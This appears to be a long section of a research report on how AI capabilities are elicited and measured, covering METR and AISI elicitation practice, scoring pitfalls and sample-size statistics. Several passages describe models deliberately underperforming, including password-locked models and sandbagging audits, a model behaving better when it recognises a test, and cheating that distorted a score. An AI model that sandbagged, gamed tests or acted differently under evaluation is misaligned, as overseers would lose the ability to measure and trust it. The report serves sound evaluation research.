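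Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied in 2023 improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. People often turn these figures into a range, as AISI did when it described the improvements as comparable to increasing training compute "between five and twenty times", but twenty isn't an upper limit. The figures can't be converted directly into points on a test, and multiplying them together would assume that the techniques don't overlap. Developers now train many models to reason at length and use tools, so some of the gain measured in 2023 is probably present in a current model before the evaluator does anything.

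Between late August and early September 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), the models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in basic scaffolds, but matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time, in better-suited scaffolds where they advised other agents. METR concluded that the models did not exceed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) notes that METR expected its results to be underestimates because the agents had limited computing time and METR had limited time to improve the scaffolds.

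In 2024, METR reviewed around 150 failed runs by GPT-4o and judged that about half the failures could plausibly be fixed with general improvements that weren't specific to the task. This gave good reason to expect better results from further work on elicitation.

Token budgets have grown a great deal. METR originally limited each run to 2 million tokens because that seemed too high to matter, according to a 2025 comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, where the choice is described as "possibly outdated by now". By November 2025, METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million. Staff time spent on elicitation has not always grown as much. In a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model and warned that other scaffolds might produce much better performance.

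For some recent models, elicitation is no longer the largest source of doubt. eWeek reported in July 2026 that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was scored. The scaffold effects in METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect were all far smaller.

### When a test gives the model too much help

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and report a score that no real user could obtain. For Humanity's Last Exam, the figures in McFadyen and colleagues imply that the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. Without feedback, about 33% of runs contained at least one right answer. That rose to about 50% when the model was told after each attempt whether it was right. The reported 11.9-point gain from a larger budget is the average of a 15.5-point gain with feedback and an 8.3-point gain without it.

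Someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer can't supply that feedback or tell which of a dozen different answers is right, so even the 33% is more than they would get. The team had anticipated part of this problem and removed the multiple-choice questions, because a model with unlimited attempts could have solved them by guessing.

They also rescored the runs without feedback by counting only the first or the last answer, which they considered closer to real use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

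The team published no figures for this analysis, but their resubmission results show that counting only the first answer, without feedback, would lower the success rate by 5.3 points on FrontierMath, 8.4 on TerminalBench, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam and 12.7 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The finding of no change on SWE-Bench Pro must therefore refer to the last answer. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best of several answers recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks, so a user with a good way of choosing could get part of the higher score.

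McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above 0.38 out of 1. On the other three benchmarks it rose by 3 to 6 points. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs, presumably because the problems needed more than a tenth of the budget.

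Some of the HealthBench gain may be an artefact of scoring. McFadyen and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge and compared it with two stronger ones. Where the stronger judges agreed, GPT-4o mini overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2 and underrated a similar share. Best-of-ten scoring keeps the highest score, so it favours overrated answers. The team argues that errors in both directions cancel out, but that would be true of an ordinary average, not of a best-of-ten score. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one answer in ten was overrated by more than 0.2 would be 84%. The errors cluster on particular questions, which lowers the figure, but they would still tend to inflate a best-of-ten score. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because its judge wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

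An evaluation can fairly give a model feedback and repeated attempts when the user would have them too. A programmer can run tests, a mathematician can use a proof checker, and an attacker can see whether an exploit works on a copy of the target software. Attempts may still be limited, since repeated failures on a live network could alert its defenders.

People sometimes also help agents more directly. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes long, realistic projects in which a person may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. In one example, Claude agents with substantial scaffolding built a C compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, over several weeks. Projects like this can reveal an ability long before a standard benchmark would, but they show only that an agent can do the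 job with that much support.

### Reporting a curve for a particular user

For a test with pass-or-fail tasks, an evaluator can show the effect of the budget with a simple curve:

S(t) = (runs that succeed within t tokens) / (all runs)

One set of long runs is enough to estimate a model's score at every smaller token budget, because the evaluator only has to record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. The estimates for small budgets can be slightly misleading if the model is told its token limit, since it might work differently under a smaller one.

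Readers can't do this with most published scores. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on their seven benchmarks, including papers, system cards and leaderboards. Forty-two gave no token limit, and 28 didn't state how many answers the model could submit. The team therefore based its "typical" budgets partly on the minority of sources that disclosed a token limit and partly on its own conversions of time and turn limits.

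The relevant part of the curve depends on who would use the model. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and their access to computing power. A realistic test of a model answering a patient's medical question might allow one conversation, a small budget and no feedback, and score the final answer. If the user is a criminal group looking for software flaws, the test should allow tools, long runs, many attempts and a way to test each exploit.

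Such a group could easily afford large token budgets. In AISI's tests with Irregular, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and 5% of runs succeed, a working attack costs $200 on average, so a low success rate may be less reassuring than it looks. AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the token budget grows, because more runs succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway.

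An upper-bound claim should describe the user as well as give the success rate, for example "succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs at 50 million tokens, for an attacker who can test exploits but cannot fine-tune the model". The evaluator still has to show that the prompts and scaffold were good enough to support that claim. Token prices are falling, so others will be able to afford budgets that only well-funded groups can afford now. A curve of success rate against token budget that extends to those budgets already covers that case, whereas a score at one small budget would require a new test.

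## How can evaluators show that they elicited enough?

Evaluators can document a thorough search for better prompts, tools and training. They can also try their methods on a model whose hidden ability they already know and see how much of it they recover. Neither approach rules out a better, untried method, but together they can support a claim about what a particular group of people could get out of a model.

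### METR's guidelines

In March 2024 METR published step-by-step guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities. The guidelines are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do with moderate further improvement, without having to make all the improvements themselves. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, examines why the model still fails, and then treats failures that are easy to fix differently from failures that may reflect a limit of the model.

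Basic elicitation includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. The scaffold must at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in its context (the text it can take in at once). If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best. A new model should not be noticeably worse than its predecessors at basics such as following instructions.

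The evaluator then improves the set-up on development tasks and keeps the test tasks for the final score. They can stop improving it once they have fixed every spurious failure and either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the top five and seen new types emerge.

METR sorts failures into spurious ones, real ones and tradeoffs. Suppose an agent has to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and then repair the code. Three invented runs show how the sorting works:

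| What went wrong | Type of failure | What the evaluator may do if it happens on a test task |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the scaffold cut off the end of the instructions, so the agent never learned where to save its repair. | Spurious | Fix the bug and rerun the task, patch the error and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. |
| The agent found the right file but misunderstood how two simultaneous payments interfere with each other. | Real | Leave it as a failure, provided there was an honest attempt to fix such errors on the development tasks. |
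| The agent checked every step so carefully that it ran out of tokens. | Tradeoff | Repair it like a spurious failure, or try to fix the problem on the development tasks and accept any failures that remain. |

The last run is a tradeoff because an instruction to check less would help here but cause mistakes on other tasks. A fix for a spurious failure should work on nearly any task. METR adds that an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot a spurious failure in the model's behaviour, and that the model should repeatedly err in the same direction, such as always assuming a task is easier than it is. Some cases are still hard to classify. For example, METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as spurious, but giving up on one approach too easily as a tradeoff.

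METR's guidelines make it easier to raise a score than to lower one. Evaluators may repair spurious failures fairly freely. They may alter a task that looks too easy only if it has a clear bug or if people who retry it also find it easier than before. If exclusions and reruns lower the total score significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. This makes sense for a test of dangerous abilities, where an underestimate is the worse error. In a comparison between two models, the same rules would favour whichever model's failures were checked more closely.

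METR also lists warning signs that something has gone wrong:

- Repeated runs of one task give wildly different scores, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, or a lucky guess may earn a high score.
- The model often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- The model sometimes passes extremely hard tasks, which again may mean that guessing works.
- The score on the development tasks is much higher than on the test tasks. The set-up may fit the development tasks too closely, and METR suggests trying a less specialised version to see whether it does better on the test.

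Evaluators can check the whole procedure by applying it to a reference model such as GPT-4 and confirming that the score is reasonable. METR intended to specify an expected score after a full trial.

Finally, the evaluator writes a report that explains every test run with a less than perfect score. They also sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR limits the declaration to known approaches that would predictably produce large gains, because another team that tried 100 strategies might well find one that works.

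### Whether the sorting works

When METR published version 0.1 of the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with them or confirmed that the three types of failure behave differently. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and warned that misclassifying failures could make the result too high or too low.

METR later tried this sorting on failed GPT-4o runs. It took one mistake from each of 152 runs and classified 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It then tested whether repairs would help, using ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. METR rewound each run to the mistake, generated new actions until one avoided it, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent got stuck repeating itself.

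With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate after repair is wide, from about 12% to 74%. METR had also picked a type of mistake that it expected to be easy to fix. Still, the result suggests that many runs with a spurious failure would have failed anyway for another reason.

The guidelines let evaluators either repair a spurious failure or count it as a success, and this choice can change the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and 51% of its 60 failures are spurious, as with GPT-4o. If the evaluator counts all 31 of those as successes, the score rises to 71%. If the evaluator instead repairs them and only four in ten succeed, the score is about 52%. Two evaluators who agreed on which failures were spurious could therefore report scores 19 points apart. The higher figure is a cautious choice for an upper-bound claim, but an accurate estimate requires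 repairing the runs and checking how many succeed.

Someone also has to read every failed test run, which takes a lot of work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of 6,390 cybersecurity runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. At that scale, evaluators need software to flag likely problems, and they have to check a sample of its results by hand.

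METR's more recent evaluations rely heavily on help from developers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, along with access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire. Refusals and unfamiliar scaffolds are common reasons why outsiders underestimate a model, and this help addresses both. It also makes the result depend on the developer, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

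Readers can't always inspect the assurances either. METR's Lucas Sato said that the public report on GPT-5 left out the specific wording of its "assurance checklist", but that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

### Keeping the search honest

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist of good experimental practice. Researchers who follow it establish a baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They also fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. The baseline shows how much the elicitation added, and the pilot can reveal a broken tool before the team spends its budget.

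AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These records also help a reviewer. A final score of 30% is much more informative if the reviewer knows that the team tried twelve prompts, three scaffolds and fine-tuning, and that the last eight changes made no difference.

Leakage is a problem because evaluators try many set-ups and keep the best. Suppose a team compares 20 prompts on 25 tasks, and every prompt has a 50% chance of solving each task. On average, the best prompt will score close to 70% by luck, but only about 50% on new tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) calls the failure to use separate data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

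It recommends splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for getting to know how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

These shares are rules of thumb. With 100 tasks, they leave only 20 to 30 for the final score, which makes that score imprecise. A much smaller share for tuning would be enough if there were thousands of tasks.

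METR's procedure has evaluators read failed test runs and repair some of them. This is compatible with a strict split between development and test tasks only if the repairs are general, such as fixing a bug that cuts off instructions, because adding a hint for one particular test task is tuning on the test.

The right amount of tuning also depends on the purpose. OpenAI says in its guidance on third-party evaluations that a standard set-up may be best for comparing systems but can understate ability when it omits features that help a model. NAAIMES wants evaluators to score all models in the same way, but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do.

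### What people could extract and what deployment could trigger

Evaluators can elicit capabilities thoroughly and still answer the wrong question. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much dangerous performance a person could get from a model through prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if something in deployment triggers behaviour that the test did not show.

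Suppose a company uses a model to maintain its servers. It may want to know whether a criminal who obtained the model could turn it into a hacking tool, and whether the model could attack the servers on its own, even though it performed poorly when testers asked it to try. Skilled testers can stand in for the criminal, but it is much less clear what could stand in for the model's behavior in deployment.

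For human-bounding elicitation, Redwood recommends comparing the testing team's labour and skill with those of the attackers it represents. If the team is larger and more skilled, its best result is a reasonable bound on what the attackers could achieve. For example, a hundred full-time contractors might outdo the lone terrorists who would try to misuse a model. This argument is much weaker once a developer has released the weights, because no team can represent the whole research community.

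For generalization-bounding elicitation, the evaluator has to explain why the model would not underperform in the test. One option is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to help with any request. The developer must then list the ways the model might underperform, show that helpful-only training would remove most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely. This training would probably remove a general reluctance to cause harm, but it might not remove deliberate underperformance on a few important tasks.

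The other option is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, and the training penalises it for doing so and changes its behaviour. Having few tasks makes this method less reliable. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training, a model might hold back on just one of the other five, and the training would never have addressed that behaviour.

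Human demonstrations can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to copy the humans might do worse than one using its own methods.

METR's guidelines and AISI's checklist mainly address which abilities people could extract from a model. Tests on models with known hidden abilities provide some evidence about whether elicitation misses abilities that a model has.

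### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Evaluators normally can't tell how much an elicitation method has missed, because they don't know the model's full ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows what a locked model can do, and the researchers tried to reach that score without the password.

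An evaluator can express the result as the share of the hidden ability that the method recovered:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of what was hidden.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. They covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked performance on others too, even when they had different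 passwords.

Recovery was worse in several conditions. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often remained far below their hidden ability, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. In the error-explaining task, even good reference answers did not restore full performance, probably because the models couldn't imitate them well.

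The team also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and needs no demonstrations. This often worked, but only if the locked model was already right some of the time. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, and it failed entirely when the locked model produced random text. This is a serious limitation for evaluators, because reinforcement learning may be the only option left when no human can demonstrate an ability, and it works least well when the model shows no sign of having that ability.

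In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. Another team had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours without training the models itself, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three that were not underperforming.

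The investigators then had another 80 hours, in which they could also fine-tune the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, whereas training on other tasks or against refusals did not.

The demonstrations also raised some honest models' scores, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This matters a great deal to an investigator looking for deliberate underperformance, but less to an evaluator who wants an upper bound. One demonstration is unlikely to teach a model a new skill, so the higher score is the better estimate whether or not the model was holding back.

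The fine-tuning results are encouraging, but they don't show that fine-tuning would work on a model that had come to underperform on its own. In both studies, researchers trained the models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from such models. Their study also had too few models to estimate a detection rate. In a small experiment with simple functions, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained in the locked state from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

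These results also don't show whether an evaluator chose a good scaffold or a large enough token budget. To check everything at once, the evaluator would have to run a locked model through the whole evaluation. METR suggested this in its guidelines but did not require it.

### Finding the smallest rate a test can detect

Evaluators can use the same idea to check a propensity test. They plant a behaviour at a known rate, for example by training a model to lie to its user in 2% of runs, and see whether the test detects it. They can repeat this at several rates to find the lowest one that the test detects reliably. Chemists check their instruments similarly, by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample.

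The calculation is the same as for a rare success that an evaluator might miss. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction r of runs and the scorer notices a fraction s of those, n runs have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once only if r is at least about 3/(n·s). With 300 runs and a scorer that catches 60% of lies, r must be at least about 1.7%. Finding no lies in such a test therefore can't support a claim that the model lies in fewer than 1% of runs.

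False alarms raise the limit. If the scorer also flags 1% of honest runs, an honest model would produce about three flags in 300 runs, so a single flag is weak evidence of lying. The evaluator would have to require at least seven flags to keep the chance of wrongly accusing an honest model below 5%. To reach seven flags 95% of the time, a model would have to lie in about 5% of runs, roughly three times the original limit. Evaluators therefore also need to test models without the planted behaviour, to measure the false-alarm rate.

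The limit applies only to the planted behaviour in the situations tested. A model trained to tell obvious lies at random is easier to catch than one that slightly distorts the truth only when a customer is about to cancel a contract. Evaluators can plant subtler lies and lies that depend on the situation, but they have to think of those situations first. A model that recognises the test may also behave better during it than elsewhere.

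### Can any search be enough?

Barnett and Thiergart object that no principled test shows when elicitation is complete, and this applies to everything described so far. METR in effect accepts this by limiting its declaration to known approaches. But an evaluator can still make a narrower claim and give others a way to challenge it.

A stopping rule lets a reviewer check that the team did what it said it would do, but not how much improvement remains. In METR's review of GPT-4o, the five most common of the 17 types of mistake made up about 74% of the total. A team that stopped after those five could leave about a quarter of the failures unaddressed. The rule also depends on how the team groups its failures, since broader groups take fewer steps to work through.

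Having a second team try to improve the score is a better test of the declaration. In a companion protocol, METR judges elicitation by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the score on the test tasks. If an independent team with similar resources tries and fails, the claim becomes much more credible. If it succeeds, the size of the improvement is a direct estimate of the elicitation gap. Both teams may still know the same published techniques and overlook the same alternative, and neither can try techniques that haven't been invented yet.

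To allow for future improvements, the evaluator adds a safety margin to the measured score, based on how much further work might raise it, and compares the total with the danger threshold. To estimate this margin, METR (2024) compared agents based on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It acknowledged that the tasks might be at just the difficulty where improvements to GPT-4 agents had the most effect, which would make the margin too large. It also thought that people with access to the weights could probably do considerably better than it had, which would make the margin too small.

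Those models are now very old, so there is little reason to expect the same margin to suit current models. AISI also found that gains from larger token budgets ranged from almost nothing to a great deal depending on the task, so evaluators need a separate margin for each kind of ability.

The METR protocol allowed for uncertainty by setting a very low threshold. Under it, METR considered a model with a horizon score under one hour unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%), even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. A threshold that low no longer helps with leading models. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already well over two hours, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because METR has changed how it calculates time horizons since the protocol.

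Evaluators can also check their forecasts later by comparing them with what people eventually achieve with the model, as METR recommends. Over time, this would show whether an evaluator's margins tend to be too small. The comparison needs a stable set of tasks, and METR's revision of its task suite has already made one of its forecasts hard to assess. The comparison also misses anything that criminals achieve and don't publish.

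Redwood Research recommends repeating the elicitation periodically as methods improve, so that the developer can respond if a model turns out to be more capable than expected. This works only while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't withdraw them or add safeguards, so the original margin has to cover every improvement people make while the model is in use.

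## How many tasks and runs does a claim need?

To distinguish two models with true success rates of 50% and 55%, an evaluator needs about 1,560 questions per model, or roughly half that if both models answer the same questions. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases requires about 3,000 cases without a failure. Both figures assume that the questions or cases are independent. Repeating a few tasks to get thousands of runs provides far less information than running thousands of independent tasks.

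### These questions or others like them

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. The evaluator might want to report its success rate on those 100 questions, or its success rate on all similar chemistry questions. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

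The best estimate of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be 70% for both, but the uncertainty is different. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently next time, so enough repeated runs can measure it almost exactly. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because its estimate depends on which questions happened to be in the set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

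Benchmark accuracy is the right target for a developer who wants to know whether an update broke anything on a fixed list of tasks. Most claims about ability or safety are about generalized accuracy, because they are meant to cover more than the tested cases. A safety claim, for example, is meant to cover harmful requests beyond the 100 in the test. The rest of this section is about generalized accuracy unless otherwise noted.

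### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If every question gets the same number of runs, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √[(V + W/K) / n]

where n is the number of questions, K is the number of runs per question, V is the variance of the model's true success rate from one question to another, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically move if the evaluator repeated the study with new questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

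Extra runs reduce only W/K, while extra questions reduce everything. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, which makes V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. For 100 such questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per question | For these 100 questions | For all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
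| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

The last column never falls below 2.9 points, the same value that 300 questions would give with one run each. An evaluator who does 10,000 runs on 100 questions therefore learns no more about the wider population of questions than one who runs 300 questions once each.

Extra runs help more when a model's answers to the same question are less consistent. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, and their performance differed less between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate more on the logic problems, while extra questions would help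 more on the table problems.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails a different 30% each time. The researchers run each task five times to tell these cases apart.

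Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero, which some evaluators do to avoid the problem. In an example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so its success rate on each question becomes either 0 or 1. W falls to 0, but V triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question the standard error is unchanged, and more runs per question can no longer reduce it.

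More tasks can't solve every problem either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably each of 22 agent benchmarks would rank the same contestants under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1.

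An evaluator who wants to compare models, and not just products, should therefore spend part of the budget on more scaffolds. The figures are rough because the study's nine main benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues also projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

### Telling two models apart

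Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, A and B, on the same questions is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to be able to detect.
- z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm. For the usual 5%, it is 1.96.
- z₂ depends on the statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists. For 80% power, it is 0.84.
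- ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the gap between the two models' true success rates.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances of the two models.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per question.

If the models answer different questions, once each, the term in the middle is simply p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are their success rates. For 50% and 55%, this is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and the number of questions per model is

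n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

With only 200 questions per model, the smallest difference the evaluator could detect with 80% power would be about 14 points. A study of that size would usually miss a true 5-point improvement, so "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the models are equally good.

Using the same questions for both models helps because they tend to find the same questions hard. Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

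SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' separate standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. If r = 0.5, the variance falls by half and the evaluator needs about 780 questions instead of 1,560. If r = 0.2, they need about 1,250. This calculation requires question-level results, so a reader who has only two published averages usually can't do it.

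Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, because detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 in a worked example. The example assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their difference, ω², is then 1/12, but Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. The correct number of questions is about 730.

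The example also leaves out run-to-run variation. This is reasonable if the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to each answer, but not if the model has to reason or use tools first. With W = 1/6 for both models, as in the earlier example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,630 questions with one run each, or 1,020 with ten runs each. A target of 1,000 questions is therefore sensible for a difference of this size, but only with repeated runs.

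Few agentic evaluations have close to this many tasks, since tasks that take a skilled person hours are expensive to write. METR used 170 to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Evaluators with so few tasks can still detect large differences, and they can calculate in advance how large a difference must be for them to detect it.

### Questions that share a source

Questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one piece of software. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the answers aren't independent. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

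SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum counts every such pair in both orders. When a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

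The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled the standard error on a set of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in several languages, but added only about 10% on another reading test.

When planning an evaluation, it is easier to use the design effect, a standard formula from survey research:

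effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of questions or runs per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, every result counts in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single result.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems made by varying templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The correlation within templates was 0.74, so those 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

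Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The correlation within projects was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. An evaluator can't tell how large the effect is just from knowing that the tasks are related.

Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a common one, which repeatedly resamples whole groups to estimate how much the score varies. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. They never contained it with one project, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ.

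Evaluators can get that information from earlier results. Qiu estimated ρ from data outside the test sample and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which restored their coverage to 93–98%. On SWE-bench, results from ten other systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. The correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and coverage then fell as low as 76%.

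### Claims that something almost never happens

Safety claims are often about rare events, and the best result an evaluator can get is no failures at all. With perfect elicitation and scoring, the earlier formula for the chance of this in n independent trials reduces to (1 − p)^n, where p is the true failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

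For 100 trials, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The bound is one-sided because the evaluator is only worried that the true rate might be higher.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes from the same arithmetic that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% if the prompts are roughly independent. Showing that a model is better than one with a known failure rate takes more prompts. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is only ten times more likely to get through 458 prompts without a failure than one that fails 1% of the time.

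Whether a bound is low enough depends on how much the model will be used. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million conversations a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that models which seem safe in tests can produce rare harmful outputs that would still occur at the scale of deployment. The paper offers a method for estimating the rate of these outputs with fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, because the evaluator has to build an unsafe version of the model.

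All of these bounds are much weaker if the evaluator repeats a few scenarios. Suppose a team writes 20 scenarios in which a model might deceive its user, runs each one 50 times and sees no deception. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.3%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the effective sample size is

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39

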